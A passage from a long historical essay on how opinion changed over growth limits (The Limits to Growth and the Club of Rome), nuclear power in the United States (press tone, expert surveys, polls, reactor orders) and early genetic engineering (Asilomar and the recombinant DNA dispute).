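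Other loops hold growth back. When population rises faster than food, each person eats less and more people die. When industry uses up the best ores, it has to put more capital into mining and has less left to invest elsewhere. These checks act late. A newborn needs about fifteen years before it can have children, and some carcinogens take up to twenty years to cause illness. Population can keep growing for as long as 70 years after families have shrunk to replacement size. Growth can therefore pass a limit well before anyone feels the effects, a pattern Meadows and colleagues called overshoot and collapse.

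The standard run starts in 1900 and assumes no great change in human values or in the way population and industry had worked for the hundred years before the book. It also assumes that the world's resources in 1970 would last 250 years at that year's rate of use. Industry grows until it needs an enormous supply of raw materials. Mining absorbs more and more capital, and eventually investment can't replace machines as fast as they wear out. Industrial output falls, and so do farming and health care, which depend on it. Population keeps rising for a while and then drops as food and medicine run short. The modellers then changed the assumptions one after another.

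| Assumption | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| The same, with farm yields doubled | Pollution |
| The same with perfect birth control, without the higher yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
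| All of these together | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution at once, before 2100 |
| Births held equal to deaths from 1975, no other change | Resource depletion |
| Population and capital both held constant | Stable at first, then a slow decline as resources run short |
| Both held constant, plus recycling, pollution control, soil care and longer-lasting machines | Stable through 2100 |

Technology fails in these runs because each improvement happens once, while growth repeats every year. At 3% a year, output quadruples in about 46 years, so cutting pollution per unit to a quarter delays the problem by that long. In the run with doubled yields, industry soon produces four times as much, and pollution climbs despite the controls. *The Limits to Growth* and its critics disagreed mainly about whether technology improves in single steps or keeps improving as fast as the economy grows.

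In the stable run, average income per person came to about $1,800, half the American level at the time and three times the world average. But in a more realistic version, in which couples choose to have two children instead of births exactly matching deaths, delaying the same policies from 1975 to 2000 left resources severely depleted.

Meadows and colleagues repeatedly denied that the model runs were predictions, and they left the vertical scales off the graphs to make the point. Yet they also wrote that, without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest", which a reader could reasonably take as a prediction.

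### The critics and the reply

The book's launch in Washington in March 1972 drew hundreds of dignitaries and the world's press. The popular summary came out before the scientific report was complete, as the Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* acknowledges, so early critics could not check the equations. The Yale economist Henry Wallich still dismissed the book as "Nonsense."

The most thorough reply came from the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, which published *Thinking About the Future* in 1973 (*Models of Doom* in the United States). According to MacNeil, the Sussex group objected to the model's assumptions and imprecise statistics, and argued that enough technical and social progress could overcome natural limits or keep postponing them. The Sussex group and researchers at the Bariloche Foundation in Argentina also complained that the model ignored inequality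 between countries.

Economists concentrated on prices. William Nordhaus and James Tobin of Yale thought the drag of natural resources on growth was more likely to decrease than increase. As fossil fuels grew scarce, their price would rise, people would use less, and firms would have a reason to develop substitutes. Solow, who had answered the structuralists on automation, made much the same objection to *The Limits to Growth* in 1973. Carl Kaysen had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1972 that the important limits are social, political and economic, since investment can create farmland by draining swamps or irrigating deserts.

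Others asked who would lose if growth ended. Anthony Crosland, a British Labour minister, called the opponents of growth kindly and affluent people who wanted "to kick the ladder down behind them".

The MIT team replied to the Sussex group in the same volume and rejected its demand for precise data. *The Limits to Growth* argues that the structure of the feedback loops determines whether a system grows, levels off or collapses, and that better numbers change only the date. It also argues that new mines or new technology would postpone the crisis without removing it. This reasoning answers the complaint about data better than the complaint about technology. If recycling, yields and pollution control improve every year as fast as output grows, the structure has changed and the collapse no longer follows. The critics couldn't show that improvement would continue at that pace, because their evidence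 was that it had done so in the past.

The Arab oil embargo and the recession of 1974 seemed at first to confirm The Limits to Growth. Dennis Meadows said in 1975 that nothing had happened to change the book's basic ideas. A June 1975 essay in The New York Review of Books argued that these events did not support the book, because governments had caused the oil shortage and the year's food shortages came from how the world distributed its grain, close to a third of which went to animals. The essay also criticized the economists. Copper cost about $2,000 a ton in December 1973, over $3,000 in April 1974 and about $1,500 in December 1974, so its price was a poor guide for a mining company deciding what to build for 1985.

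### Did the Club of Rome change its mind?

In April 1976 the Club met in Philadelphia, with a large bank as the main sponsor, and speaker after speaker called for more growth. Silk wrote in *Call for new world order*, a report for *The New York Times*, that the Club now considered further growth essential for ending world poverty and keeping the peace. Time's *Club of Rome Revisited* said that the Club had "reversed its position". Peccei denied this. He said the book was meant to jolt people out of assuming that growth could continue indefinitely, and now that it had done so, the Club could turn to the gap between rich and poor countries. He called the shift part of an evolving strategy.

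The Club's commentary, printed at the back of the book in 1972, supports part of what Peccei said. In it, the Club rejected any brake on growth that would freeze poor countries at their existing level of development, and asked rich countries to slow their material output while helping poor ones grow faster. The "selective growth" that Time's *American Notes* attributed to the Philadelphia meeting is similar. But the Club also wanted to redirect society "toward goals of equilibrium rather than growth", and that aim was gone by 1976.

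The Club of Rome had mostly abandoned its earlier position by 1974. Its second report, *Mankind at the Turning Point*, recommended "organic growth", and its executives conceded that the real limits were "social, political and managerial", which is roughly what Kaysen had told them. The change took about two years and was partly a response to criticism, and newspapers noticed it only at the end.

The book's authors did not join the Club of Rome in changing position in 1976. Dennis Meadows told one conference that alternatives to growth did not mean an end to progress, according to the CIA's *'Limits to Growth' Conference*. He was not retreating from the book, which had already said that education, art and science could grow indefinitely. Mbewe and colleagues warn against treating the Club's history and the book's as one story, and citing 1976 as proof that the authors recanted makes that mistake.

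### The model against the record

The Los Angeles Times' *25 Years After 'Limits to Growth,' the Earth Betters the Experts* compared the book with events. World population was on course for barely 6 billion in 2000, not the 7 billion that Meadows and colleagues had expected. Food production had almost doubled on about 5% more land. Inflation-adjusted metal prices had fallen, though Meadows's team had expected steep rises, and reserves of key metals were still enough to last for decades.

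The simplest calculation, which estimated that oil would last 20 years, failed badly because it treated known reserves as all the oil there was. Known reserves were 455 billion barrels in 1970. By the late 1990s they were about a trillion, although the world had burned roughly half a trillion in between, so the total found was some 1.5 trillion barrels, more than three times the 1970 figure. The 50-year estimate, which assumed five times the known reserves, was much closer to a sensible guess, but newspapers tended to quote the 20-year one.

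Later researchers who tested World3 itself judged it more favourably. According to the Wikipedia entry *The Limits to Growth*, a 2008 study by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found that thirty years of data compared favourably with key features of the standard run. Herrington (2022) began comparing newer data with a recalibrated version of the model in 2020. The closest matches were a run with doubled resources, which ends in a collapse from pollution, and a run with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline.

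The standard run's agreement with the data up to 2008 is weak evidence of collapse, because the run still shows mostly growth by then and many models in which growth continues would fit those decades too. Meadows and colleagues claimed validity for each run only up to the point where growth stops.

Researchers also dispute whether the economy can grow without using more materials. By the 1990s the world economy was producing more value from each ton of material, which Donella Meadows called the biggest surprise of the 25 years. MacNeil cites researchers who find no evidence that total resource use can fall worldwide while the economy keeps growing. Both can be true, but total use is closer to the book's subject.

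### Converts and newcomers

*From Abundance to Scarcity* (Boulding, Kammen and Lipset, 1978) contains lectures that the three gave in October 1976. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset quoted Rudolf Klein's remark that man's future, according to professional prophets, was "changing almost on a year to year basis". Five years earlier futurologists had worried about automation and nuclear war, and now they worried about an overpopulated and overproducing world. Lipset took this as a sign that scholars follow short-term changes of mood like everybody else. But a field can change its subject without any of its members changing their minds, so it helps to track the views of individuals.

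Robert Heilbroner comes closest to being a convert. He signed the Triple Revolution memorandum in 1964, and in 1966 he still worried that output would outgrow what people wanted to buy. Lipset reported that by the mid-1970s Heilbroner agreed that growth must cease and expected a struggle over income between the working class and the better-off upper third of the country. He had reversed his view of how much the economy could produce, but he was alarmed about American society both times.

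Kahn still expected abundance in 1976. In *The Next 200 Years*, published that year, he and two colleagues forecast a world of 15 billion people with an average income of $20,000 by 2076, up from $1,300, which requires growth per person of about 2.8% a year for a century. *Limits to the growth debate* suggests that hostility to the limits school inspired the book as much as faith in technology did. Solow was unconvinced by the alarms about machines and resources. Wallich thought that economists had glorified growth too much after the 1957–58 recession, but he still dismissed *The Limits to Growth*.

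The economist Kenneth Boulding was an early advocate of limits. Meadows and colleagues credit him with proposing, in 1964, that births be held equal to deaths, and they cite his 1966 essay on "spaceship earth". He made these arguments during the automation debate, when far fewer people were listening. When more people began to listen, he grew more cautious. He noted that falling birth rates had already made the Club of Rome's population projections obsolete, and he placed the end of expansion in a fairly distant future.

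Most of the new voices came from outside the automation debate. Forrester, Peccei and the Meadowses neither signed the memorandum nor sat on the 1966 commission. They also had little to do with the counterculture. Altronovecento's *Su Aurelio Peccei* calls Peccei's connection with the protests of 1968 loose and indirect. According to Melsted, Mody and colleagues, the historian Matthias Schmelzer argues that the Club drew mainly on OECD staff and studies from the 1960s. They consider Peccei's business work in Latin America an equally important influence. If Schmelzer is right, some of the doubts about growth began inside the institutions that promoted it, and some of the Club's founders may have changed their minds about growth without the published record showing it.

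Politicians took up this pessimism late, after the oil embargo and the recession. By 1975 Henry Kissinger was publicly complaining about the prospects of industrial civilisation, and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, said that practically all the curves of the time led to catastrophe. Neither man gave up on growth as a policy.

In this small sample of elites and some technical experts, replacement was more common than conversion. *The Limits to Growth* had sold about 3 million copies by 1976, but sales don't show how many readers agreed with it.

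Meadows and colleagues at MIT still saw value in technology. "We are technologists ourselves," they wrote, and they considered recycling, pollution control and contraception vital to a stable world. They worried about radioactive waste, but wrote that nuclear fission had already lifted the approaching limit on fossil fuels.

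## Nuclear power: press coverage turned while most scientists stayed in favour

In 1972 Meadows and colleagues counted nuclear fission among the technologies that had pushed back the limits to growth. By the end of that decade the American press had turned against it. The public followed in the early 1980s, but most scientists never turned against it. Researchers polled or counted all three groups at the time, so the order of these changes is fairly clear.

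### What Baumgartner and Jones counted

According to *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), Americans were convinced in 1955 that atomic electricity would be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, after billions of dollars of public and private spending, they were just as convinced that nuclear power was dangerous and somehow devious. Baumgartner and Jones wanted to explain how an industry with that much money and official backing could lose. The text is the proposal for their 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, which also covers pesticides, smoking and several other issues.

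They compared yearly records to see whether changes in attention came before changes in policy. They used the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of magazine articles, to measure the amount of press attention, and sorted its entries to measure tone. They used an index of congressional hearings to measure the attention of Congress. They also drew on *The New York Times*, a directory of interest groups, regulatory records and stock indices. Because attention can change when the underlying problem does not, they collected figures on the problem itself, which they called "reality checks".

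They proposed that an issue can gain attention through a "wave of enthusiasm", during which governments build institutions to promote it, or a "wave of criticism", during which opponents gain access to those institutions. Nuclear power had a wave of enthusiasm in the 1950s and was in a wave of criticism by the 1970s.

The proposal dates the turn only to the two decades after 1955. It also wrongly treats "Americans" as a single group, when about 60% of them still supported nuclear power in the mid-1970s. At that time, critics held the hostile image that Baumgartner and Jones described, and the press increasingly presented it too.

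The political scientists Stanley Rothman and S. Robert Lichter measured coverage of nuclear safety on network television and in the leading news magazines from 1970 to 1983. They described the results in *Whose 'expert' views on nuclear power?*, which The Christian Science Monitor published soon after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Antinuclear stories outnumbered pronuclear ones by two to one, which gives a tone of −0.33. Coverage was already negative before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and grew more negative afterwards.

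A fourteen-year total does not show the year in which the tone of coverage turned negative. But before Congress replaced the Atomic Energy Commission at the start of 1975, The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* already described the commission as under constant attack and nuclear power as in "deep disfavor" among environmentalists. The press had therefore probably turned by the early 1970s.

### How opponents got a hearing

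For most of the 1950s and 1960s, very few people had a say over reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and run them, but the Atomic Energy Commission and a single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, kept tight control, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. The government owned the nuclear fuel. From 1957, the Price-Anderson Act capped what a firm would owe after an accident. Anyone who objected to a reactor had to complain to the commission, which was responsible for promoting nuclear power as well as regulating it.

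Opponents got round this by raising objections that other institutions had authority to hear. One was that reactors discharge warm water. IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support* traces the opposition of the 1960s mainly to environmentalists who worried about the effect of this water on streams. Fallout from weapons tests later led people to ask about radioactive waste from reactors too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history of these years has chapters on thermal pollution, emergency cooling, radiation standards and the lawsuits that led to the Calvert Cliffs decision. In that case, in 1971, a federal appeals court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to weigh environmental damage for itself before it licensed a plant. The commission's judgement on reactors was now subject to environmental law and the courts.

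Williams, in *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*, describes one camp of opponents that intervened in the commission's licensing hearings and put moratoria on state ballots, and another that took non-violent direct action at reactor sites. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the old commission's regulatory work, without the duty to promote the industry. Congress dissolved the Joint Committee two years later and divided its work among several committees.

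Baumgartner and Jones call such a change "subsystem collapse". *Subsystem collapse* quotes a definition in which interests "not generally supportive of the involved industry" become able to intrude on policy in critical ways. Opponents could do this without a majority of voters, because a court case needs only a plaintiff and a licensing hearing needs only someone willing to argue. The policy could therefore begin to change while most people still approved of it.

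### What scientists and officials thought

The public fight over nuclear power made experts seem split. Cohen and Lichter tested that impression by surveying people who made or influenced nuclear policy, and reported the results in their 1983 article *Nuclear Power*. In October 1980, a year and a half after Three Mile Island, they mailed a fourteen-page questionnaire to 472 people in seven groups, including utility presidents, regulators and the heads of environmental organisations, and 274 replied. Cohen and Lichter compared these answers with a separate survey of 279 energy scientists.

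| Group | Favour developing nuclear power, fast or slowly | Call its risks unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear industry | 98% | 2% |
| Outside experts | 95% | 1 in 8 |
| Energy scientists | 95% | 1 in 5 |
| Congress | about 4 in 5 | 1 in 4 |
| Regulators outside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | about 4 in 5 | 3 in 8 |
| Activists | 0% | 100% |

About 70% of both the outside experts and the energy scientists wanted to proceed rapidly, while two-thirds of the activist leaders wanted to dismantle existing plants. Comparing the columns shows that at least 15% of the energy scientists must have favoured development while calling the risks unacceptable, so some people who chose "proceed" evidently had doubts that this question did not measure.

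The sample has other weaknesses. The nuclear industry supplied 127 of the 274 replies, there were only twelve activists, and just 27% of those asked in Congress replied. The "outside experts" included scientists at national laboratories and consultants at firms that served the nuclear industry, so some were not fully independent. Cohen and Lichter acknowledged that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's enthusiasm might reflect regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to protect the industry it oversees, but they replied that independent scientists held much the same views.

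Lichter and Rothman's larger poll supports that answer. Before Chernobyl, they questioned 1,000 leading scientists and engineers chosen at random from *Who's Who* listings. Respondents endorsed the safety of American plants by about six to one, a tone of +0.71, and two in three said they would live near a reactor. The support also lasted. In 2015, the Pew Research Center found that members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science were more favourable to nuclear power than the general public was (Canadian Underwriter, 2015). Nearly half of the 3,748 members polled worked in biology or medicine and only 243 in engineering, so the result reflects the views of scientists in general more than those of people who knew reactors.

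None of these surveys followed the same experts over time. They show that most experts favoured nuclear power in the early 1980s and in 2015, but not whether support was higher in 1960.

### Ideology, news and what critics of the theory say

Rothman and Lichter thought that journalists had misled the public about expert opinion. News magazines cited more than two experts critical of nuclear power for every supporter, and television cited five, although six in seven experts thought American plants were safe. This was partly because scientists who opposed nuclear power were more willing than others to go public. They published less in academic journals than their colleagues and much more in popular magazines.

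Rothman and Lichter (1987) argued in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that for certain elites, worry about risk was partly a surrogate for ideological criticism of American society. They also argued that journalists' ideology influenced their reporting, which was partly responsible for the public's mistaken view of scientists' opinions. Cohen and Lichter's activists fit the theory in one respect. They rated 11 of 13 possible problems with nuclear power "very serious", from reactor design to sabotage. Cohen and Lichter suggested that such people may worry about each danger because they oppose the technology, rather than the reverse.

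Public support for nuclear power did not fall in the early and middle 1970s, which counts against the strongest version of the theory that hostile coverage drove opinion. *Nuclear power and public perception* cites a poll with 66% in favour, up from 57% in 1971, and also complains that a minority's views dominated the news. Coverage may have taken years to change opinion, or people may have believed it only after an accident, in which case the accident is part of the explanation.

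According to *Nuclear reactions*, most demographic factors except gender had only a modest influence on attitudes to nuclear power after Three Mile Island, and trust in the industry was at a record low. An ideology held by a few elites would not by itself spread unease so evenly across the population. Rothman and Lichter could reply that elites held the ideology and news coverage spread the worry, which is consistent with the surveys but hard to test.

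*Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, a review of the long poll series by the sociologist Rosa, offers a simpler explanation. The industry had promised safe operation, cheap electricity and no serious trouble with waste, and accidents and rising costs undermined those promises. People also came to distrust many institutions, especially those connected with nuclear power. The press had real events to report, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the departure of three nuclear engineers from General Electric to join antinuclear groups. Rosa's account explains why the public lost confidence, but not why television quoted so few of the scientists who had kept theirs, so it does not undercut Rothman and Lichter's figures on that point.

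Cohen and Lichter conceded that the activists were not necessarily irrational. Most decision makers thought technical and economic questions should decide nuclear policy, while activists put environmental, social and moral questions first, so a scientist's view that a reactor is safe enough would not settle their dispute.

In 1989 the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani sorted the coverage by frame, the central idea that tells an audience what an issue is about. They treated public debate as a contest between frames. In their account, a frame gains ground when it suits popular culture, journalists' habits or recent events, or when powerful people promote it, and readers combine it with what they know from experience and conversation. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, the two dominant frames after Three Mile Island were "public accountability", in which firms and officials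 had failed in their duty, and "runaway technology", in which the machine was beyond anyone's control. *Time* put the reactor on its cover with the words "Nuclear Nightmare". Reporters then looked for bad construction and poor management at other plants, and Chernobyl strengthened both frames.

Frames also show that opponents changed their arguments. *From Hiroshima to Three-Mile-Island*, which adapts Gamson and Modigliani's method, finds four successive antinuclear arguments over 34 years, labelled Pandora's Box, Mirage, Devil's Bargain and Mirage Two. Counting favourable and unfavourable stories misses these changes, because an article about fallout and one about broken promises of cheap power both count as unfavourable.

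### The public before and after Three Mile Island

Pacific Northwest Laboratory's *Understanding Public Perspectives on Nuclear Energy* (1978) reviewed more than 100 surveys for the Department of Energy. In the national surveys, mostly from 1975 and 1976, about 60% of people supported nuclear power, 23% opposed it and 17% were undecided. Support exceeded opposition in all 55 studies that asked for a general opinion, with no clear trend from 1974 to 1976. More men (65%) than women (46%) supported it.

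Both policy images of nuclear power, cheap energy and danger, were present from the start, so the dominant image could change without anyone inventing a new one. In 1960 a slight majority of supporters told pollsters that atomic power would make electricity cheaper, and 54% of opponents said it was dangerous. After the 1973 oil embargo, supporters talked more about the need for power, while opponents still focused on safety.

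On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, melted after the reactor lost cooling water. In a Harris poll before the accident, Americans who wanted more nuclear plants outnumbered those who did not by 26 percentage points. Shortly afterwards the gap was one point. Resources for the Future tracked the gap through the rest of the year. Support recovered as the story left the headlines, and by August the gap was 19 points. It shrank again around the time a presidential commission published its report on the accident in late October, and opponents twice outnumbered supporters. By January 1980 supporters led by 12 points, about half their lead before the accident.

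The Three Mile Island accident changed beliefs about safety little. In the week after it, 30% of respondents called nuclear plants "not so safe", two points more than in October 1978. Some people thought the accident proved that the emergency systems worked, since nobody was hurt, while others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. Opinion had started to shift before the accident. In October 1978, Harris found a strong majority against having a nuclear plant in their own community for the first time, by 56% to 35%, and the result was almost the same after the accident.

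Small changes in wording had large effects on the results of these polls. Among twelve questions that linked new plants to a statement about safety, the share opposed varied by 40 points depending on how strong the promise of safety was.

Lasting majority opposition came in the 1980s, though accounts differ on when. Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America* (1985) cites Cambridge Reports findings of 53% for and 29% against building more plants just before Three Mile Island, and about 60% against later. IEEE Spectrum, which interviewed Rosa, reports that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, mostly alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Yet Rosa's own article says the public was ambivalent after Three Mile Island until Chernobyl "crystallized" opposition. The 60% figure supports the earlier date, since it was published a year before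 Chernobyl.

### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities were at first reluctant to build reactors. According to the pro-nuclear physicist Bernard Cohen, Congress pushed them into it, partly with the threat of government competition, and orders eventually peaked at close to fifty plants a year. Orders then stopped, which Poberejsky and Gex (2024) link to the change in opinion. They argue that Three Mile Island turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American fleet.

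*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) presents evidence against the view that the accident stopped reactor orders. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40% of all cancellations came before 1979, and utilities placed their last order in 1978. So whatever stopped the orders began at least five years before the accident.

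They suggest the main cause was slower growth in demand for electricity. Demand had grown by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, but growth fell to around 3% after the oil shocks. A utility that planned ten years ahead at 7% would have prepared for almost twice its current demand, when at 3% demand would have risen by only about a third. Utilities ended up with too many power plants. They normally aim for a reserve margin, the capacity they hold above peak demand, of 15 to 20%, but the national figure was 27% in 1974, 35% in 1975, and at least 30% every year from then through 1984. Interest rates of up to 20% then made long building projects ruinously expensive. Builders had also started many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete, which made costly changes almost certain.

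Safety rules did raise costs after 1979, especially for plants already under construction, and Koomey and Hultman don't deny it. But France, Germany and Britain had delays and rising costs without an accident like Three Mile Island. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Nuclear Energy Meets Climate Change* cites an analysis of the reactor containment building, the largest component. The analysis attributed only about 30% of the building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 directly to safety spending, and the rest mainly to design changes that used more material and to falling labour productivity.

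Economics explains reactor orders better than opinion does, but it doesn't explain why opinion changed. In 1970s polls, only 5 to 20% of opponents said nuclear power cost too much or caused unemployment, and most talked about danger. The effects of economics and opinion overlap in the licensing hearings and court cases of the early 1970s, which could delay a plant while interest on its loans mounted, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

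| Who | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| News magazines and television | Coverage mostly unfavourable | Probably by the early 1970s |
| Courts | Calvert Cliffs decision against the Atomic Energy Commission | 1971 |
| Utilities | Every later order ends in cancellation | After 1973 |
| Federal regulators | Separate regulator replaces the commission | 1975 |
| Public, about a plant nearby | Majority opposed | October 1978 |
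| Public, about more plants anywhere | Lasting majority opposed | Early to mid-1980s |
| Scientists | No reversal | None |

The public comes last, roughly ten years after the press. By the time most Americans opposed new reactors, no utility was ordering any.

### The return to favour

Public support recovered slowly, and the date of its recovery depends on the poll question. IEEE Spectrum reports that support on a common question rose from a low in 1988 to between 46% and 52% in polls from 1999 to 2001. But Rosa cites a March 1999 poll in which 60% opposed building more plants and 26% favoured it. Another poll that year, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*, found that 45% favoured using nuclear energy and about a third opposed it. People apparently accepted existing plants more readily than new ones.

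Gallup has asked Americans since 1994 whether they favour using nuclear energy for electricity. Support reached a record 62% in 2010 and was 51% in 2015. In 2016 it fell to 44%, with 54% opposed, the first majority against (Common Dreams, 2016). This last drop came five years after the Fukushima accident in Japan, too late for the accident alone to explain it. In March 2025 Gallup found 61% in favour and 35% against.

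| Year | Question | For | Against | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | General support, typical national survey | 60% | 23% | +0.45 |
| 1978 | A plant in your community | 35% | 56% | −0.23 |
| 1999 | Building more plants | 26% | 60% | −0.40 |
| 2001 | A plant in your area | 34% | 63% | −0.30 |
| 2016 | Use of nuclear energy | 44% | 54% | −0.10 |
| 2025 | Use of nuclear energy | 61% | 35% | +0.27 |
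| 2026 | A plant in your area | 45% | 53% | −0.08 |

Public support took about forty years to recover, counting from the opposition of the early 1980s to the clear majority of 2025. The last swing, from a majority against to 61% in favour, took nine years and only restored the level of 2010. Opinion on having a plant nearby was still unfavourable in March 2026, more than 47 years after Harris first recorded a majority against. *2025 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2025) reports a higher figure of 72% in favour, up from a roughly even split four decades earlier. Bisconti's polls offer no middle answer and the firm has links to the industry, so Gallup is the safer guide to the level of support, but both show it rising.

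Much of the recent gain in support for nuclear power comes from worry about energy. The American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025) quotes Gallup's view that Republicans and independents drove the increase, and that people were becoming more open to nuclear power as a low-emission source. Gallup also noted that technology companies had pledged to expand nuclear power as they built more AI data centres. Bisconti Research (2026) found support strongest among people who call energy a serious problem. Climate change alone had not won majority support in 1999, when Rosa's figures showed 55% against nuclear power even as a way to cut the pollution that causes climate change.

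In Gallup (2026), 46% of Americans wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power and 25% wanted less, compared with 32% and 35% in 2019. Construction has not kept pace. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the last two large American reactors to open, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and cost about $16.5 billion per gigawatt, double the original estimate. Constellation Energy plans to spend $1.6 billion to reopen Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, which is next to the reactor that melted down, and sell its power to Microsoft for twenty years.

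## Genetic engineering: alarm, boom and the European dispute over crops

Most scientists never turned against nuclear power, but scientists raised the alarm about genetic engineering in 1974. They began to withdraw their warning about three years later, while politicians were still drafting laws in response. About twenty years after that, many Europeans turned against genetically engineered crops that their regulators had approved, while Americans mostly went on eating the same crops.

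The first dispute was about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different sources. They put the joined DNA into a bacterium, which copies it each time it divides.

### A phone call and a moratorium

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people. Berg at first saw no real danger, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), but Mertz dropped the experiment.

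Two years later the technique became much easier. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, joined two plasmids, small rings of bacterial DNA, that carried antibiotic resistance, and bacteria copied the combined ring. Boyer announced the result at a conference in June 1973, and the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. By October John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to make bacteria copy frog DNA.

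The academy asked Berg to lead a panel, which published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already carry, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids. The panel also urged caution about putting any animal DNA into plasmids, because many animal cells contain sequences in common with tumour viruses. These requests were not legally binding. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although it dismayed many of them.

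### The meeting at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to resume the research. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and military uses. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but did not. Berg and Singer later defended the narrow agenda, saying that time was short and such uses were still speculative.

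Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) follows the meeting day by day. The scientists had almost no data on the hazards, and they had stopped the experiments that would have supplied some. They therefore ranked experiments by how dangerous they imagined each could be and matched precautions to the rank. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed laboratories. The British biologist Sydney Brenner also promoted biological containment, which meant using bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory.

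Several participants thought the precautions were excessive. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called for an end to the moratorium without the strict categories that one working group proposed. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked the group's members which of them had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they had to admit that most had little experience. On the third evening a lawyer explained how an injured worker might sue, and hinted that the secretary of labor might write the rules. His talk seems to have done more to produce agreement than the talks on viruses. On the last morning the meeting approved a provisional statement, with four or five people voting against it.

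A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the statement the next day as interim rules. The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. According to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), the guidelines bound only NIH-funded research, but the other federal agencies adopted them too and most companies chose to comply.

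### Politicians took up the alarm as scientists dropped it

*Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the dispute in the Boston area, dates the peak of concern among molecular biologists to 1974. By the time they met at Asilomar, most were discussing how to do the research safely rather than whether to do it.

Press accounts spread the worry beyond the meeting. Fredrickson, the NIH director during the dispute, remembers the reporters who attended as respectful and full of praise. *Doomsday*, a 1977 report in Time, describes newspapers that "erupted with scare headlines". Both accounts may be right, since only sixteen journalists attended and the headlines came from many more papers. Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing on the subject two months after the meeting.

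The sharpest local fight was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. The city council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day the NIH published its guidelines. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, an old opponent of Harvard, warned that something like a Frankenstein might crawl out of a laboratory. At the council's request, the universities paused experiments that required laboratories with stricter safety controls, and the council set up a citizens' review board. *A Controversy On Tape*, a study of the dispute's oral histories, describes a board of nine members (eight in *Time*'s account) that cross-examined experts on both sides for five months. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

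The members of the Cambridge board represented ordinary residents, and after months of evidence they settled on nearly the same rules as the NIH. This is good evidence that people without scientists' expertise could reach the same conclusion as scientists. It is weaker evidence about the general public, most of whom never heard the evidence at that length.

Congress accomplished less than the council, passing no law that specifically regulated recombinant DNA research. Johnson names ten bills and one House resolution on the subject from 1977 to 1980, and the full number was probably about sixteen. Some would have banned the research until the government had assessed its risks, while others would have licensed laboratories. Committees finished work on two bills, Kennedy's S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House, but neither reached a vote of the full chamber. The last bill, S. 2234,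 introduced in January 1980, would only have required private laboratories to report their work, and Congress did not act on it.

The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the failure to pass a law to divisions in Congress, where some members wanted strong penalties and others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to local governments. Scientists' change of mind also mattered. Sullivan's newspaper report *Legislative the Laboratories*, written as Kennedy's bill advanced, noted the irony that several people who first raised the alarm were now working to stop the strictest provisions. In June 1977, 137 delegates at the Gordon Conference, the annual meeting that had started the process in 1973, signed a letter to Congress against the bill, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* in *Reason*,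 a libertarian magazine that opposed regulation. Kennedy withdrew his support in September, and in October the Senate majority leader had the bill set aside.

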